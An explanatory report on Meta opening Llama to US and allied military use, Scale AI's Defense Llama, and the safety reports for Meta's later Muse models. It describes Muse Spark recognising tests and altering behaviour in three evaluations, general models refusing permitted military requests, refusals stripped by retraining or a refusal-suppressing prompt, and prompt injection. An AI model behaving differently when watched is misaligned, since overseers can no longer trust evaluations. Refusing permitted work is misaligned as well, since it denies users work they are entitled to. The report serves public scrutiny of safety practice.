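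Anthropic kept its bans on weapons and cyberattacks when it offered its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta could have published a similar list of bans. It could not have checked a copy running on a classified network, but contractors would at least have known the limits.

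### Defense Llama

Scale AI announced its military version of Llama 3 on the same day as Clegg's post. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the model as a tool for planning military or intelligence operations. In one example, a planner asks how an adversary might attack a US base and then looks for ways to counter it. Only approved government users can access the model, through Scale's platform.

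Scale built Defense Llama because ordinary models kept refusing military requests. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who led the company's federal work, said that an officer who asks for help in an exercise and is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop closed. Scale therefore trained Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and used human feedback to match the writing style of the intelligence agencies. In a demonstration, a rival model refused to discuss the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs.

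Removing those refusals is reasonable for trained users on a closed network, since Meta designed the refusals for the general public. But Meta's published safety results for Llama 3 therefore do not apply to Defense Llama. A developer who retrains a model has to test it again, as Meta's responsible use guides advise. Scale is not known to have published any test of how often Defense Llama gives wrong or unlawful advice.

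DefenseScoop reported that Scale had worked on the model "over the last year", though Llama 3 had been out for less than seven months. It also reported that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces around the world, already had the model. Meta's public policy had forbidden military use throughout that period. Scale describes the product as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta must have known about it, and presumably approved it, before Clegg publicly disclosed the arrangement.

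### Wider access in 2025

Meta extended access twice in September 2025, first within the US government and then abroad. On 22 September the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for federal agencies, added Llama to OneGov, its programme for making single arrangements that cover the whole government. GSA (2025) said it had verified that Llama met federal requirements, but did not list them. Washington Technology's *Meta offers agencies access to its open source AI models* (2025) presented that assurance as the main benefit, because agencies could already download the models.

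Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) explains that the arrangement "required no procurement negotiations" because there was nothing to buy. A negotiation would have been an obvious occasion to write down what agencies may and may not do with Llama. The announcements also leave open how the ban on operating critical infrastructure applies to federal agencies, some of which run dams and power lines.

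The same week, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) confirmed the Five Eyes access and extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government", which gives the government an informal say in who may use the models for defence. Galvin (2025) reported the extension for Euronews.

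This fits poorly with the policy's exclusion of EU companies and residents, which covers both Llama 4 models. The exclusion might not apply to a French or German defence ministry, which is arguably neither a company nor a person. It plainly applies to a private contractor in Munich, which would need separate permission to use Llama 4 or would have to use a text-only model such as Llama 3.3. Kaplan did not mention the exclusion or specify which versions the allies could use.

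### Known deployments

Most of what is known about military use of Llama comes from Meta and the companies selling products that use it. The best-documented case is SOFChat, a chat and analysis system at US Special Operations Command. Relying on a company statement, Taylor (2025) reported in *Generative AI contract extended between Legion and USSOCOM for secure network operations* that the command had extended its contract with the startup Legion Intelligence to cover secure and classified networks. In July, Legion Intelligence announced that SOFChat was available across the command for work including mission planning and intelligence analysis. In a separate release, the company credited Llama with helping it meet the command's needs.

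Meta (2025) claims that SOFChat lets special operations forces write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. Meta does not explain how anyone measured these gains, or whether the faster reports were as accurate as the old ones. Writing a report in ten minutes instead of three hours is not worthwhile if an analyst then misses an invented detail.

Meta also describes a Llama-based model from EdgeRunner AI that runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It can translate, work out how much food and water a unit needs, and suggest where an aircraft could land safely. Meta doesn't name any unit that uses it. The Army's Combined Arms Support Command worked with Meta on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs using AI and augmented reality.

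Lockheed Martin uses Llama widely, but mostly internally. It added Llama to a tool that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using to search and summarise company data (Lockheed Martin, 2024). That figure covers the whole tool, so it may include people who had used it with other models. Lockheed's engineers later used Llama to build a virtual expert on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government flight simulator, so that programmers new to the system could write compatible code.

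The Pentagon's largest AI announcements in 2026 involved other companies. In May, it signed agreements with eight firms, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Reflection, to put AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). Martin (2026) counted seven firms in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Meta is not known to have signed such an agreement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Breaking Defense (2026) that using open-source providers was "a new effort here at the department". This seems to conflict with Meta's account of wide adoption since 2024, unless he meant only direct agreements with the developers. By the end of August, the Pentagon's general AI portal offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

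Scale AI's military business kept growing. The Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $100 million in September 2025 and another for $500 million in May 2026 to sift data and help with decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). There is no public confirmation that this work uses Defense Llama. Either way, Meta has a large interest in the work. It bought 49% of Scale in a $14 billion deal in June 2025 and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025).

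Free downloads also leave fewer records than paid services. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The documents were heavily redacted but showed what the companies had agreed to build. An agency that downloads Llama needs no such contract with Meta, so anyone looking for the terms would have to request the agency's contracts with firms such as Scale or Legion.

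### Meta's case for military use

Clegg's main argument is that American open models should become the global standard, so that it reflects openness, accountability and respect for international law. He expects factories, banks and governments around the world to build on one open family of AI models, much as software developers built on Linux and Android. China is investing heavily in its own open models.

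This is a good argument for releasing capable American models but a weaker one for allowing military use. A bank in Brazil will choose a model on cost and quality, and it has little reason to care whether Lockheed Martin uses the same one. Kaplan's practical argument is stronger. An agency can run Llama on its own machines, train it on secret data and install it on devices in the field, without sending anything to an outside AI company.

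Meta had commercial and political reasons too. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors the week before that he wanted the public sector to adopt Llama "across the US government". Two people with knowledge of the company told The New York Times that its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, and that reports about ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot built on Llama, had added to their worry. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, had cited Llama in calling for export controls on AI. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read Clegg's post largely as lobbying on that question. He doubted that Meta had put the partnerships together in response to ChatBIT, because it had had only a few days to do so. Scale's earlier work on Defense Llama supports his doubt.

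### The charge of inconsistency

Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. The objection is legally weak, because a company that writes a licence can grant exceptions to it. Meta was also consistent in calling the Chinese army's use unauthorised, since it had given permission to US agencies but not to the Chinese army.

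The moral objection is harder to answer. Meta put military use in the part of the policy about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", and military use carries that risk even when the user is American. The exception makes the rule depend on who is using Llama rather than what they do with it. Clegg's implicit answer is that the US and its allies have committed to using AI lawfully. Many people would accept that as a reason to treat them differently, but Meta could then have written the distinction into the Llama 4 policy, where everyone bound by the ban would see it.

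The exception has a better defence than Clegg's. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had ignored the ban, so keeping it in force for everyone would have mainly held back American contractors, who had reason to obey it. But the same reasoning makes the ban look less useful as a safety measure.

### Consent from users and developers

Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, also argued that people who use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might be helping military programmes without knowing it, because Llama powers AI features in those apps. That would happen only if Meta trained a later model on people's posts or conversations and then offered that model to armies, since a copy of Llama on a Pentagon network does not learn from what somebody types into WhatsApp.

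In 2024, Assaad could object only that Meta had not been open about its training data. The objection became much stronger in April 2025, when Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 partly on its own users' posts and conversations. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2015 could hardly have foreseen that use, let alone agreed to it. But each user's contribution to any military system is tiny, as is that of each website that other companies' models learn from.

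Outside developers have a related complaint. Clegg said open source benefits from "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world", and some of them may have improved Llama tools while relying on the ban on military use. But contributors to ordinary open-source software already accept such use, because open-source licences cannot forbid it.

Her remaining worry was that an open model is easier for an enemy to study. The base weights of Llama 3 are public, though Scale's version and its training data are not. An adversary could still practise prompt injections on the public model, and some would probably also work on Defense Llama.

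### Reliability

The most specific criticism of Defense Llama concerns an advertisement on Scale's website, which showed a user asking which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting harm to civilians. The model suggested three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to specialists, who found it useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said the answer contained factual errors, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the US does not have, and that nobody could sensibly answer without knowing more about the building. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, thought the answer would be more dangerous for a non-specialist, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes.

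Scale replied that the image was a hypothetical example and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as the output of the deployed model. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment. Scale's reply has some merit, and in the live demonstration for DefenseScoop the model did list factors such as the hardness of the target and the distance to civilian buildings. But Scale chose that demonstration, and no munitions expert is known to have assessed it. Without published tests, outsiders can judge the model only from marketing material.

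Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that no US targeting team was using a language model like this to choose weapons, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room". If he was right, the immediate danger was small, but the product was also of little use for the job shown in the advertisement. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, worried that people who plan strikes could bypass their legal obligations by consulting the model.

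Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that language models are highly inaccurate in work that needs precision, and that human reviewers cannot be expected to catch every mistake. She was commenting on the US military's use of generative AI in general, not on Llama. Tadross argues that it is more dangerous not to adopt these tools than to adopt them "in a measured and responsible way". He expects them to let fewer people at a headquarters work through more data and decide faster, though that would also leave fewer people to notice when the model is wrong.

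## Safety documents for Meta's Muse models, which followed Llama

In 2026 Meta moved its main effort from Llama to a new family of models called Muse, and at first it did not release the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first model, which people could use through the Meta AI assistant, on 8 April. Version 1.1, which *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presents as a model for tasks that involve tools and computers, followed on 9 July.

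Meta resumed offering downloadable models in August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate a larger model. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The total is about twice that of the largest Llama 3.1 model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two names refer to the same model, though Meta gave the open version extra safety training.

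Muse Spark Open was not Meta's newest or strongest model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had released version 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the weights. Meta also wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

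### The framework for Muse releases

Meta updated its Frontier AI Framework for the April launch and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, shows how the company applied it. The three weapons outcomes are much the same as in 2025, but Meta has added loss of control, the risk that a model undermines the people and systems overseeing it.

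A model is now high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any of the framework's threat scenarios. Meta may release such a model only after adding safeguards and checking that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower". The key decision-makers for Muse Spark were the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and the director of alignment and risk. Wang also leads the laboratory that builds the models, so this was hardly an independent check.

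Meta assesses the risk of each deployment, so the same weights could be moderate risk inside Meta AI and high risk as a download. Its April assessment concentrated on two of the three weapons outcomes because outside software could not yet call Muse Spark directly. The third outcome was highly skilled groups developing novel biological weapons. Meta thought Muse Spark might carry similar risks there, but postponed a full assessment until a later deployment required one. A download gives users more freedom than any hosted service, so Muse Spark Open looks like a deployment that should have triggered the full assessment.

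### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

Meta concluded that it could not rule out that Muse Spark, before safeguards, was high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower. By July, Meta had again reported a "high risk" finding before safeguards, this time for version 1.1, and still rated loss of control as moderate or lower.

The April report also gives Llama 4 Maverick's scores on biology and chemistry tests, which are not in the Llama 4 model card. Meta included them for comparison, a year after releasing Maverick.

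| Test | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.2% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7% | 26.1% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Analysing DNA sequences with software | 97.3% | 75.5% |
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| Weapons-related chemistry, multiple choice | 85.6% | 77.1% |

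Muse Spark scored well above the human expert baseline on the first three tests. Maverick was far behind it on practical troubleshooting but close on multiple-choice biology, where most recent models do well. These results give some support to Meta's decision to release Llama 4, but Meta set no pass mark for the tests, so they cannot show Maverick's risk level. If Meta ran any such tests in 2025, it could have included the scores in the Llama 4 card.

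Meta sometimes describes the results more favorably than the scores justify. It writes that Muse Spark was on par with or above its peers on all but one of five computational biology tasks, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on all five. Some of the smaller gaps may be within the margin of error, but it is hard to describe the two models as on par at finding the protein a virus uses to bind to its host, where GPT-5.4 scored 100 and Muse Spark scored 60.

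The tests closest to Meta's risk thresholds covered 44 tasks that might stop an attacker without help, from producing a chemical or biological agent to planning an operation. Meta developed the tests with the British AI company Faculty. Testers used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, with a system prompt that suppressed its remaining refusals. A language model marked the answers against rubrics written by experts, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average. Muse Spark met that standard on 67% of the chemical tasks, 50% of the biological tasks and 92% of the operational tasks.

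The model had no web access or other tools, so Meta treats these results as a lower bound. However, the specialists disagreed about which mistakes should count as critical failures, and Meta left critical failures out of the scoring. An answer could therefore earn most of the points despite containing an error that would ruin the attempt.

Meta then added three safeguards: refusals, detection of persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. Its hosted assistant refused 98.0% of one set of dangerous biology prompts, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison probably favours Meta, because Meta tested its own finished product but used the rival models through interfaces that lack some of the protections in their consumer apps.

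Outside specialists had a larger and more visible part than in any Llama release. Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped with the weapons assessment. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined, which could make a model look safer than it is. In Meta's follow-up, this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, and none of those three concerned dangerous abilities.

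| Subject | Llama 3.1 paper | Llama 4 card | Muse Spark report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Uplift study with people, no statistics | Evaluations, no results | Scores on many tests, no uplift study listed |
| Risk level before safeguards | No formal level | None | High |
| Cyberattacks | Scores | One-sentence conclusion | Scores |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Not covered | Scores |
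| Rival models in safety tests | Mostly unnamed | Unnamed | Mostly named |
| Outside evaluators | None named | None named | Several named |
| Everyday policy violations | Charts | No results | Described without figures |
| Versions retrained by an attacker | No test reported | No test reported | Excluded |

The Muse Spark report is much better than either Llama document on catastrophic risks, but in one respect it is worse than the Llama 3.1 paper on everyday harms. Meta writes that it checked its assistant against its content policies in many languages and compared it with competing systems, but does "not provide quantitative results" for this work.

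Meta measured the model's knowledge, but without an uplift study, people can only guess how much that knowledge would help someone in a laboratory.

### Whether the evidence carries over to open weights

Most of the safeguards that reduced Muse Spark's risk to "moderate or lower" work only on Meta's servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model's trained refusals, which retraining can remove.

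Meta disclosed in April that it had not assessed malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed "a threat model of a user without access to model weights". That assumption was reasonable for a model inside Meta AI but does not hold for Muse Spark Open. Meta had also promised further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different settings or released versions with different risks. It published one for at least one hosted version, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the risk levels stayed the same.

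In the October announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta acknowledged that open weights need separate consideration. It said it had given the model additional safety training, that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and that the model met the thresholds for release. The announcement contains no safety figures. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement also does not mention the most important test, which is of a version retrained to remove the refusals.

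Extra safety training helps against people who use the model as supplied, including through hosting companies, but it is weak protection against the people in Meta's threat scenarios, who could alter the model. Tools for altering Muse Spark Open were available on the first day, when PyTorch announced support for further training. Developers need such tools for ordinary work, but Meta should assume in its tests that attackers have them too.

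It is also unclear how Muse Spark Open reached the required risk level. Meta had rated two earlier versions as high risk before safeguards, and 1.2 is newer than both. Meta might have found 1.2 less dangerous than the earlier versions, which would be surprising. It might also have counted the extra safety training as a sufficient safeguard, or decided that the release added little to what attackers could already get from other open models.

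The last of these is the best argument available, and the April report offers some support for it. On the 44 high-risk tasks, Meta compared the helpful-only Muse Spark with an unnamed open-weight model close to the best then available:

| Tasks | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% |
| Biological threats (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% |
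| Operational execution (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% |

A gap of two chemical tasks and one biological task is too small to show a real difference between the models. If the same held for version 1.2, an attacker would gain little from downloading it. But these results are for the first Muse Spark. A helpful-only model is also not the worst case, because nobody has trained it to be good at the dangerous task. The argument also has the same weakness as the 2025 framework, since both let risk rise gradually from one release to the next.

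Other developers had already published more direct evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI released *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for which its researchers trained their open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that was below OpenAI's high-risk level. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar fine-tuning study on the company's Inkling models, and testing by four independent organisations. Thinking Machines also used rivals' models as the baseline, but it tested for the worst case first, and it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models.

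Muse Glimmer needs its own safety evidence because people can run it on a personal computer, where none of Meta's monitoring applies. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* gives the commands for doing so. The 30-billion-parameter model is probably less dangerous than the one it imitates, but Meta cannot establish that from the refusal rates of its hosted assistant.

### Licences and use rules

The two downloadable Muse models have very different terms. Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

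| Subject | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Banned, with unpublished exceptions | No restriction in the licence |
| Removing safety measures | Banned | No restriction in the licence |
| EU companies and residents | No licence | Same rights as anyone else |
| Harmful use | Meta may end the licence | The licence gives Meta no power to end it for this reason |

Glimmer's users still have to obey the law, but a defence contractor no longer needs a private exception, and a researcher studying the model's refusals can remove them without asking Meta. Glimmer has no equivalent of the weapons clauses that Meta added to its Llama policy in 2024. The Open Source Initiative approves Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, which settles the old complaint about the "open source" label, at least for the licence.

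Muse Spark Open has a custom Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it for free, which implies that others must pay or ask permission. Chen (2026) also stressed the release's conditions in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Copies by other companies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, carry the same licence label. Meta's announcement does not cover military use, circumvention or EU users. Llama 4's rules on these may not carry over, so developers would need to check the Muse licence itself.

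Meta has become less reluctant to offer multimodal models in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, gives 8 April as the date Muse Spark went on the EU market, the same day it launched. The Irish research group AIAL scored the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness in its *Muse Spark* (2026). Opening the weights would not free Meta from all such duties because, as Constantin explains, the Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models.

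### What remains online for Llama

Llama's documents were still available in August 2026. Meta listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models on its developer site and linked to Llama's protection tools and the Developer Use Guide. It also still answered licence questions in its FAQ and linked to Llama's technical documentation and code.

The documents have moved, however. The version of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* on the developer site links to the use policy on that site. An older copy of the *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* on Hugging Face gives an address on llama.com, as does a copy of the Llama 4 licence kept by the software company Wind River. The licence incorporates the policy by linking to it, so users with older copies need Meta to keep the old addresses working, or they have to find the text elsewhere.

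It is less clear whether Meta still maintains the Llama models. Meta has released no new Llama since April 2025, and it is not known to have announced an end to support or a schedule for further fixes. It is safer for developers who still depend on Llama 4 to assume that the weights will not change.
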